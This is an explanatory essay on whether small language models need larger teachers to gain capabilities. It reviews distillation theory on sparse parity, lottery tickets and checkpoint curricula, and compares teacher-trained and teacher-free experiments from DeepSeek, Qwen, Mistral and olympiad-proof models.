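# Whether Large AI Models Are Needed to Discover Capabilities but Not to Run Them

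## The claim and what it would take to test it

A language model is a program that learns from examples to predict text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run in data centres, while the smallest useful ones have a few billion and run on a laptop. Small models have repeatedly gained abilities that only much larger ones had a year or two earlier, and many did so by learning from text that larger models wrote. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a general rule to explain this pattern, that models have to grow before they can shrink. On this view, a capability appears first in a large model, and a small model can then learn it and run it with less computation. The rule also matters for regulation, because some laws and proposals single out AI developers by how much computation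 they use for training.

Olympiad mathematics offers a concrete case. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad without outside aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* Nine months later Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, described a model for olympiad proofs with only 4 billion parameters, which fill about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. They began with a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model that another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had specialised for such problems. Then they trained it by trial and error against a grader. Finally they let it write about two million tokens on each problem, combining its own attempts as it went. (A token is a word or piece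 of a word, the unit in which these models read and write.) The scores, in per cent, are for two sets of proof problems:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Small model at the start | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating the large model's proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| After trial and error as well | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| With about two million tokens per problem | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2, the large model | 57.9 | 60.6 |

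About half of the gain on IMO-ProofBench came with imitation, and nearly all the rest came with working longer. The last two rows somewhat favor the small model, because it used about 22 times as many tokens as in a single attempt, and Qu and colleagues list no such aid for the large model.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, followed a similar route with a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them (its active parameters) on any one token. Its training included about 338,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, another large model. It reached the bronze line on the 2025 Olympiad problems in direct attempts, and with extra rounds of checking and repair it scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold line.

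### Karpathy's argument

The general claim goes back to a July 2024 post by Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, about the release of GPT-4o mini, a cheap small model from OpenAI. He wrote that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller," a sentence the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Karpathy argued that web text usually mixes thinking with facts, and that the usual training task tests how well a model can recite this text from memory. To learn the thinking, a model must therefore learn the facts as well, and storing them uses up parameters. Once such a model exists, it can help rewrite the text so that the next model learns more while storing fewer unneeded facts.

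Karpathy pictured each model helping to write the training data for the next until they produced a "perfect training set". He thought even GPT-2, trained on that set, would look strong by 2024 standards, though it would have memorized less chemistry and would sometimes need to look things up. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*.

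Part of this claim predates Karpathy. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) compared machine learning to insects that have one body for feeding and another for travelling and breeding. Similarly, a large model extracts the structure from the data, and a small one then serves the users. Karpathy added a second job for the large model, which is to improve the text itself so that any later model can learn from the result.

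The argument has two parts, and either could be wrong without the other. One is that a small model can reason well without storing many facts. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke doubts this because people learn techniques from concrete examples, and a model stripped of the examples may lose the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions that need many parameters. Comparisons from April 2026 give Karpathy some support. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, equals OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting on an overall index, with 42 points each. It scores much lower on a test of factual knowledge and of avoiding made-up answers, at −42 against −10. Small models lost facts and kept much of their other ability, about as Karpathy had guessed,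 but an index that combines many tests cannot show that reasoning has been fully separated from knowledge.

The evidence is thinner for the other half of the claim, that only a large model can do the rewriting. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Lambert observes that model-written data became useful for the later stages of training only with models of GPT-4's class, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 were too unreliable to write or judge it. But a threshold of reliability does not imply that a model needs a particular number of parameters. Karpathy words this point cautiously, saying that developers need the models' "(automated)" help. People could in principle rewrite the text by hand, so the case for using models rests on the far longer time that would take.

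### How a model learns, alone and from a teacher

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions or reason at length.

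Two rules of thumb give the cost, counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. With N for parameters and D for training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute ≈ 2 × N per token

Both rules appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025) explains that this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, because it computes corrections for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, N means the active ones. The rules leave out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which is small for short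 texts but grows with length, so they undercount the computation for very long chains of reasoning.

By the second rule, the 4-billion-parameter olympiad model uses about 8 billion FLOP per token, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a single problem that takes two million tokens. A small model can therefore still need a lot of compute to produce an answer if it uses many tokens.

After pre-training a model can improve by its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it tries problems whose answers a program can check. In the version that Li and colleagues used for one stage of their training, the model writes a group of K solutions to a problem, and each solution earns a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Training makes a solution more or less likely in proportion to its advantage over the group:

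advantage of solution i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

If two of eight solutions are right, each of those gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If none is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues removed problems that were too hard for their model, and Qu and colleagues dropped those on which no attempt succeeded. A teacher is most likely to be indispensable for such problems, because trial and error has nothing to strengthen until the model succeeds at least once. Yet models can learn a good deal from those rare successes. In a 2025 review that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'", such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

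Distillation replaces or supplements the checking program with a teacher, a model whose outputs another model, the student, learns from. In its original form the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Write c for the text so far, q(a | c) for the teacher's probability that token a comes next, and p(a | c) for the student's. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then, in the form that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give:

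loss(c) = −Σₐ q(a | c) log p(a | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. H(q), the entropy of the teacher's distribution, does not depend on the student, so reducing the loss means reducing KL(q ‖ p). This term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they agree. Ordinary training is the special case in which q puts all its weight on the one token that the text contains. The teacher's probabilities carry more information. Goedecke points out that if the text has "five", ordinary training penalises "5" and "sausage" alike, whereas a teacher gives "5" a fair amount of probability.

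A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), the teacher writes an output ŷ for each input x, and the student trains on it as on any other text, with the loss −log p(ŷ | x). Both olympiad models learned from their teachers this way. The method requires no access to the teacher's inner workings, so a company can use it on a competitor's model that it can query. Lambert notes that people in the industry usually mean this method when they speak of one company distilling another's model.

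The weakness of imitating finished text appears when the student writes on its own. An early mistake puts it in a situation the teacher's examples don't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. In the theory of imitation learning, an error rate of ε per step can add up to a total loss of order εT² over T steps. Qu and colleagues saw something similar. Their training proofs stopped at 45,000 tokens, but the student that imitated them often kept repeating itself for hundreds of thousands.

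On-policy distillation attacks this by letting the student write while the teacher scores each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, define its loss as the same mismatch, averaged over text y that the student itself produces:

loss = E over inputs x and student outputs y of [ (1/T) Σₜ KL(q(· | cₜ) ‖ p(· | cₜ)) ]

Here T is the length of y, and cₜ is the input plus the student's first t − 1 tokens. Many later versions reverse the two distributions inside the KL term, which penalises the student mainly for tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, and imitation is like watching a grandmaster in positions that a novice never reaches. On-policy distillation is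 like playing with a coach who grades every move.

### What "needed" and "large" can mean

The claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a capable small model could not exist without a larger teacher, however much its developer spent on it. One counterexample refutes that for the capability in question. In the weak version, a teacher is just the cheapest way to produce such a model. Only a comparison of costs can test this, and the answer may change as methods improve. Qu and colleagues' account of their own model fits the weak version better, because they report promising results from reinforcement learning on the small model directly and describe the teacher's proofs as a better starting point for that training. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes on which their rewards were based, so a larger model was involved with or without the proofs.

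"Large" is also ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about the claim comes from switching between its meanings. It may refer to many parameters, to much training compute, or to any stronger source. Parameters and compute can vary separately. A model of 4 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one of 400 billion trained on one trillion, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An experiment on speech recognition by Hinton and colleagues also separates the two. They trained ten models of the same size and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9 to 61.1 per cent. A single model of that size reached 60.8 per cent by learning from the average. None of the ten teachers was larger than the student, but together they took roughly ten times the training compute of a single model.

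The stronger source can also be people, or the same model with extra information. The first chat models learned from answers and judgements that people wrote. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which a model that has seen the solution or a hint teaches the same model without that information. If any source of better examples counts as "large", the claim is nearly impossible to deny, because every language model learns from human writing. The claim is substantive only if it means that the source must be a bigger or more expensive model.

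### Why the historical record is not enough

We would expect every capable small model so far to have had a larger teacher under both the strong and the weak version of the claim. A developer with access to a large model will use it whenever that saves money, even if the small model could have been trained without it, so we lack the informative case of a small model trained alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the shrinkage of these models both to distillation and to training small models on far more text than older recipes advised, which pays off when running a model costs more than training it.

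Experiments can supply the missing case by training the same small model with and without a teacher, provided that the run without one gets a fair chance. In an early experiment by Hinton and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone and 74 when trained with the large network as its teacher. However, the large network had been trained with three aids against overfitting (random disabling of units, limits on the size of its parameters, and slightly shifted images), and the small network trained alone had none of them. These figures therefore don't show how much of the gap better training without a teacher would have closed. The same uncertainty applies to the small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. A small model that fails without a teacher at one training budget might also still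 succeed at ten times that budget.

A proof that training cannot find a solution that a small network could hold would establish the strong version for that problem at any realistic budget, but it would leave open whether language and reasoning resemble that problem. Compute accounting can test only the weak version, and its result depends on how many students the teacher's training compute is divided among. Training records can refute the strong version if they document a capable small model that had no larger teacher. Microsoft's phi models cannot serve as that counterexample because they learned largely from model-written text. Measurements of how fast small models catch up show the length of the delay but not its cause. If a company goes to great trouble to obtain a rival's outputs, that suggests a teacher is valuable to it, but a teacher may be valuable even to a company that could have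 managed without one.

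## Theory: finding a solution can take a larger network than storing it

Sparse parity is the standard example of a problem whose solution fits in a tiny network but is very hard for training to find. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe it as a light bulb with a row of n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those k always changes it from on to off or from off to on. A learner sees many random settings of the switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k matter. If each switch xᵢ is +1 or −1, and S is the hidden set of relevant switches, the state of the bulb is a product:

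y = ∏ xᵢ, over the k switches i in S

With 50 switches of which 5 matter, there are 2,118,760 possible sets, so it takes only about 21 bits of information to name the right one. A network that already has the right set can compute the answer with roughly k neurons. (A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple curve. The number of neurons side by side in a layer is the layer's width.)

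The examples also contain enough information. Each one rules out about half of the wrong sets, so a few dozen are enough for a learner that checks every set. Gradient training instead adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the average error on recent examples, which works only if a partly right answer does better than a wrong one. In sparse parity, a learner that has found four of the five switches still predicts the bulb no better than a coin toss, because the fifth switch reverses the result half the time. Edelman and colleagues put the correlation between a gradient step and most of the possible answers at roughly n⁻ᵏ, about one in 300 million here, and random variation in the examples easily hides a signal that weak.

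The difficulty comes as much from the learning method as from the problem. With somewhat more than 50 correctly labeled examples, a computer can find the set almost instantly by solving linear equations modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0). This method fails when some labels are wrong, and theorists widely conjecture that any method that tolerates wrong labels needs computation that grows like n raised to some multiple of k.

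### Width as many searches at once

Edelman and colleagues prove a limit on gradient training in which the size of the network is one resource among four. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, τ the error in each gradient and δ a probability. Suppose that

r × T / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible sets)

Then for at least one hidden set, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps of training do not depend on that set, so the network has learned nothing about it. Reducing the error to τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples, and a run that succeeds with probability δ needs about 1/δ restarts. The left side is therefore roughly size × steps × examples × restarts, and for 5 switches out of 50 it has to exceed about 1.06 million. The proof assumes worst-case errors of up to τ, and a learner that exceeds the limit may still fail.

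Extra width helps because every neuron starts from different random weights. Suppose each neuron starts with connections to s randomly chosen switches. With a probability of about (s/n)ᵏ, these include all the relevant ones, and the neuron then has to pick them out of s switches instead of n, which takes far fewer examples. A wider layer is more likely to contain such a neuron. Edelman and colleagues prove, for even k, that a width of about (n/s)ᵏ suffices with about n²(s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ log n examples. If each neuron starts with a few connections, the layer needs on the order of nᵏ neurons but only about n² log n examples. If each starts with connections to a fixed fraction of the switches, the width does not have to grow with n, so a narrow network can learn the task, but the number of examples rises to about nᵏ⁺¹ log n.

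Their experiments agree with the theory. In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000, wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and fewer steps.

The idea that large networks succeed because they contain small ones with lucky starting weights comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). They trained networks to recognise images, deleted the weights that were smallest after training, reset the rest to their original starting values, and trained the smaller network that remained. It matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps, often with 10 to 20 per cent of the weights or fewer. They called such subnetworks winning tickets. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the small networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They also conjectured, but did not test, that large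 networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets.

Edelman and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on the puzzle with 5 relevant switches out of 50. They trained a network of width 100 in which each neuron started with connections to two switches. Then they removed all but the five neurons with the largest weights and reset those five to their starting values. The five neurons quickly relearned the task, whatever random seed the retraining used. When the researchers gave them new random starting values, the large majority of these five-neuron networks did not.

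So five neurons could hold the solution and, from the right starting values, could also learn it. The other 95 made it more likely that the network contained good starting values. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of switches, 10 lie entirely within the hidden five. The chance that at least one neuron starts on such a pair is about 56 per cent with a hundred neurons and 4 per cent with five. Nobody could have known beforehand which five neurons to keep, and Edelman and colleagues found them only by training the full network.

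### A lower bound on the width needed for discovery

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) distinguishes the resources needed to represent a solution from those needed to discover it. It measures a layer by its effective width, R, which is the smallest number of basic functions whose combinations approximate every neuron in the layer to a chosen accuracy. The paper uses R rather than the number of neurons because many neurons may compute nearly the same thing. R can never exceed the number of neurons, so a lower bound on R is also a lower bound on the number of neurons.

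Their main theorem concerns a family of possible targets, such as all the sets of k switches. Let D be the number of inputs and d the number of targets in the family that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. At a sufficiently fine accuracy (of order τ²/√D), any learner that succeeds on every target must start with

R ≥ c × d × τ² / D²

where c is a constant that does not depend on D. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. It assumes bounded weights, neurons whose response is a smooth curve of limited slope and curvature, and inputs that are not too spread out. The learner sees the target only through gradients, each of which may be wrong by up to τ. It must also be "zero-respecting", which means that it leaves its first layer unchanged when every gradient it receives is zero.

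The proof uses this last assumption. A layer with small effective width can pick up only a few independent signals about the target. If there are many uncorrelated targets, at least two of them produce gradients smaller than τ at every parameter. Errors of size τ can cancel these gradients, so the learner receives only zeros for either target. Its first layer therefore never changes, and it cannot tell the two targets apart.

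For sparse parity, d is the number of possible sets, so the bound grows like Dᵏ⁻²τ², while a width of order k is enough to represent the answer. With more than two relevant switches and gradients of fixed precision, the gap between discovery and storage therefore widens as irrelevant switches are added. Singh and colleagues sharpen the bound for parity by using a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights, and find that the critical value is about Dᵏ⁻¹τ², up to logarithmic factors. If N examples reduce τ² to about 1/N, this becomes

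N × R ≈ Dᵏ⁻¹

A network trained on ten times as many examples can therefore be about a tenth as wide. If the gradients are precise enough, a number of neurons proportional to k is sufficient, and finding the solution no longer takes a wider network than storing it. The theorem shows that smaller networks need more examples or more precise gradients to find the solution, not that they cannot find it.

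The accompanying experiments are very small, with 3 relevant switches out of at most 11. The sum of effective width over all training steps grew roughly as D², as the theory predicts. But some successful networks kept a low effective width throughout and took longer. Beyond a certain point, extra width made networks fit their training examples sooner but did not make them do well on new examples any sooner.

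### What a trained model gives to a student

The claim about large and small models requires that a solution take many resources to discover but few to pass on. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies this transfer under the name PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An ordinary learner receives example inputs with their correct answers, while a learner in PAC-distillation receives example inputs and the teacher itself, including its parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the PAC-distillation learner must produce a student that disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

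Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect when it can reach any desired accuracy with students from the permitted class. In that case the number of example inputs that suffices is

ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this gives 300 examples, regardless of the size of the teacher or the student, and in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. So few examples are enough because the teacher already provides every answer, and the examples only show which inputs are common. The proof uses a student that agrees with the teacher on a finite collection of inputs that includes all the examples. This student can be wrong too often only if inputs outside the collection make up more than a fraction ε of the total, and the probability that n random examples all miss those inputs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

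This result bounds the number of examples needed but not the amount of computation. The proof relies on a suitable student existing, and finding that student might take an exhaustive search. Perfect distillation into a student of fixed size also requires that some setting of the student's parameters reproduce the teacher exactly, which is hardly possible for a small language model that can store far fewer facts than its teacher. Boix-Adserà shows that without this condition, the number of examples needed to come close to the best available student can grow with the number of possible inputs.

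A separate result does limit computation. If a trained network computes a function of k hidden bits out of d, a distiller can extract an explicit description of that function by running the network on k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) inputs of its choosing, up to a constant factor, and doing some further processing. The power of d in the total computation does not grow with k, whereas theorists expect it to grow when learning from noisy examples. For parity, the distiller can choose any setting of the 50 switches, note the teacher's answer, and then flip one switch at a time. The five flips that change the answer identify the hidden set, after 51 runs of the teacher.

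Boix-Adserà takes such results as support for "Learn first, distill later". But the saving comes from being able to choose the questions, whatever the teacher's size. A person with access to the real switches could run the same 51 tests without a network. The student does need a stronger source, but the parity example doesn't show that this source must be a large model.

Ordinary distillation on random inputs does not have this advantage, because a perfect teacher's answers to random settings of the switches are just the correct answers, which the student could already see in the data. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows both this failure and a way around it, using a puzzle in which 6 of 100 bits are relevant. The teacher had a width of 50,000 and the student 100. The student learned far faster from a series of checkpoints,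 which are copies of the teacher saved during its training, than from the finished teacher.

A single checkpoint was enough if it came from the right moment. The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for nearly 10 million steps and then rose sharply. A student reached full accuracy when it trained for a million steps on a checkpoint from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, and then on the finished teacher. Checkpoints from the beginning and end of the rise, at 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, did not have this effect. In the middle of the rise, the teacher's answers were still partly wrong, but they correlated with each of the six relevant bits separately, so the student could find the bits one by one. These correlations faded as the teacher improved. Panigrahi and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified training procedure. With only a nearly perfect final teacher, a small student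 needs on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples, where d is the total number of bits. With one intermediate checkpoint, it needs on the order of d². For their puzzle, this means 10⁴ instead of 10¹⁰, ignoring other factors.

So the student benefits from the teacher's partial progress toward the answer. A competitor that can only query a finished large model cannot use it as this kind of teacher, because it lacks the checkpoints that the developer has. The help could also come from something other than a larger model. Panigrahi and colleagues point to earlier work in which deliberately changing the mix of inputs helped a network find the relevant bits without a teacher.

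A teacher can help even when it is no larger than its student, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with ten averaged speech models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They describe image datasets as "multi-view" because an image often has several features that are each enough to identify its class, such as a car's wheels and headlights. In their simplified example, 80 per cent of images show both features of their class, and the rest show only one or the other. A network quickly learns one of the features, which is enough to classify 90 per cent of the training images. Too few images then remain to teach it the other feature, so it memorises them, and it scores 100 per cent in training but only 90 per cent on new images.

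Networks with different random starts learn different features, so the average of their outputs reflects all of those features. The average also gives a student network more information than the labels do. It assigns a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes some probability of being a cat, and to match that probability, the student has to learn the feature it would otherwise have skipped. For a particular two-layer network and data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that learning from the average reduces the error of a network of the same size from about 0.5μ when trained alone to at most 0.01μ, where μ is a quantity set by the data.

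They also tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with a standard image network called ResNet-34:

| Training method | Accuracy on new images, per cent |
|---|---|
| One network alone (average of ten) | 71.66 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 76.85 |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one large network | 68.88 |
| One network taught by the average of ten | 73.74 |
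| One network taught by a single network of the same size | 73.14 |

The jointly trained network has ten times the parameters of a single one and does worse, so size alone does not explain the gain from averaging. The last row weakens the claim that students need large teachers, because a teacher of the student's own size produced most of the improvement. This required training two networks instead of eleven.

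### From toy problems to language models

These results support the part of the general claim that says discovering a solution can take more resources than storing it, but they give weaker support to the idea that the missing resource is size. In the limit that Edelman and colleagues prove, parameters, steps and restarts are multiplied together, and they suggest treating the product as total computation. On that view, a network with a tenth of the parameters could make up for it with ten times the steps, and the scarce resource would be compute. Their upper bounds for gradient training also suggest that a narrow network need not use more computation. Ignoring logarithms, width times examples is about nᵏ⁺² for the widest networks and nᵏ⁺¹ for the narrowest. The narrow networks need vastly more data, so in this comparison extra width mainly reduces the number of examples needed.

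Restarts are often a poor substitute for width, however, because a solution may have several parts that a network must find together. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with four clusters of points, for which a network needs at least four neurons, one per cluster. If two neurons settle on the same cluster and leave another uncovered, training may never correct it. If, as a simplification, each neuron settles on a random cluster, four neurons cover all four clusters in 9 per cent of attempts, and ten neurons do so in 78 per cent. Matching the larger network would take about 15 restarts of the smaller one, which means training six times as many neurons in total. With ten clusters, matching a single 35-neuron network would take about 4,000 restarts of a ten-neuron network.

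Training on easier examples first can make up for part of this. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues gave the four-neuron network easier examples during the first tenth of its training, with the distinguishing signal up to three times as strong. The network covered more clusters at moderate noise than it did with the same examples in random order, but slightly fewer at low noise. The benefit vanished in sufficiently wide networks. A developer who knows which examples are easy can therefore get some of the benefit of a larger network by ordering the examples well.

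Language may also not resemble parity. Edelman and colleagues call sparse parity a "maximally hard toy problem" because its possible answers are all uncorrelated and a partly right one gets no credit, whereas most real tasks reward partial progress. In Frankle and Carbin's work on handwritten digits, a winning ticket with 21 per cent of the original weights trained about 2.5 times as fast as the same small network with new random starting values, but was only half a percentage point more accurate. Width still helps on less artificial data. Edelman and colleagues found nearly steady gains from it on 16 ordinary tabular datasets, from fields such as finance and health care. Such gains make a large network useful but not necessary.

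Some tasks for language models may be more like the parity problem. A long proof earns no reward if one essential step is missing, so a model learning by trial and error has as little to build on as a learner that knows four of the five switches. A teacher's written solution can help by showing the intermediate steps, as the checkpoint did in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiment. If a teacher that knew the five relevant switches, whether a model or a person, wrote out their running product, the student could identify them one at a time. It would have 50 candidates for the first, 49 for the second and so on, or 240 in total, instead of more than two million combinations.

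The direct evidence for language is limited. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia and books, and it became more accurate when it learned from successive checkpoints of a larger model. They did not study students that learn from text written by a teacher, as both olympiad models did. The bounds on width apply to networks with a single hidden layer, and nobody has calculated the equivalent of d for mathematical reasoning or programming. We therefore cannot say whether a model with 4 billion parameters is too narrow for discovery or already wider than discovery requires. Researchers have to measure how much a particular teacher helps a particular student, for example by fitting distillation scaling laws to language models.

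## Experiments that train the same small model with and without a teacher

DeepSeek compared two copies of one small model, one trained with a teacher and one without. The teacher was its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the model in January, and Nature published a later version of the paper in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

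The small model was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek trained one copy for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The other copy imitated 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, and had no reinforcement learning. The supplement to the Nature paper gives the percentage of problems that each copy solved in a single attempt:

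| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | R1's solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |
| Average | 58.45 | 71.55 | 13.1 |

AIME is an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The two averages come from *Scale or Reason?* by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025). The gap is smallest on MATH-500, where both copies scored close to the maximum.

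The copy trained without a teacher learned to reason, roughly matching QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team, which scored 50.0 on AIME 2024. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical and effective, while a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still fall short. This supports the weak version of the claim, that training with a teacher takes less computing power, but it does not establish the strong version, because they report only one training recipe at one amount of computing power. The gap between the two copies may also understate how much a teacher can help, since Guo and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning after distillation would have substantially improved the distilled copy.

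Guo and colleagues had mixed results with still smaller models. Early in the project, they tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves. The researchers infer that this kind of training depends heavily on a model's capacity. But it later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3 on AIME 2024 and 18.1 on AIME 2025, while the version that Qwen had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9 and 4.6. So 7 billion parameters can be enough for reinforcement learning to work, and what the model learned beforehand may matter as much as its size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model of the next generation, scored 55.5 on AIME 2024 after being trained to imitate R1, though the different starting point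 makes the comparison imperfect.

### Qwen's comparison of costs

In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team describes a similar experiment with two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. Both copies had already been trained to imitate text from larger Qwen3 models. One then continued with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and a teacher scores every token. The team recorded how much computation each method used. The teachers in Qwen's procedure have 32 or 235 billion parameters. The training problems covered only mathematics and programming.

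| 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating larger models | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on every test and used about a tenth of the GPU hours (one GPU hour is one training chip working for an hour). Its 1,800 GPU hours do not include training the teacher. Both copies had already learned from a teacher before the comparison began. The experiment therefore shows which method is better for further training once a student has learned to reason from larger models, but not how far the 8-billion-parameter model would have got on its own.

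Lu attributes the difference in compute to the amount of feedback each method provides. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a solution carries a fixed amount of information however long the solution is, and at most one bit if it only marks the solution right or wrong. A teacher that scores every token of a 10,000-token solution gives 10,000 pieces of feedback, some of which can show where the reasoning went wrong.

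Lu's company, Thinking Machines, repeated the distillation in October 2025. According to besthub.dev's *How On-Policy Distillation Cuts LLM Training Cost by 90%*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher reached 70 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 150 training steps. This confirms that the method works outside the Qwen team. It does not give a second independent comparison with reinforcement learning, because the figure of 17,920 GPU hours for reinforcement learning is Qwen's own. The article also reports savings of nine to thirty times over imitating more of a teacher's text, but both sides of that comparison have a teacher.

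### A much smaller gap at Mistral

The French company Mistral found almost no gap. *Magistral* (2025) describes two reasoning models. Mistral trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without any examples from another reasoning model. It then used Magistral Medium as the teacher for a model with 24 billion parameters, and trained that small model in three ways. The scores are again for single attempts:

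| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Teacher's solutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Average | 53.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 |

Boizard and colleagues report an average score of 60.71 for the model trained on the teacher's solutions and 58.91 for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. These averages include two scores based on the model's most common answer across 64 attempts at each AIME problem. When only single attempts are counted, the difference is less than half a point. The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on science questions but worse on programming.

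Part of the contrast with DeepSeek's result probably comes from how well each company's reinforcement learning worked. Mistral's model reached 65.8 on AIME 2024 without a teacher, while DeepSeek's, with a third more parameters, reached 47.0. The companies started from different models, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the training recipe, but the gap suggests that reinforcement learning can do much better at this size than it did in DeepSeek's run. Mistral's teacher also scored lower on AIME 2024 (73.6 for Magistral Medium, against 79.8 for R1), so the small model may have had less to learn from it, although a stronger teacher is not always a better one.

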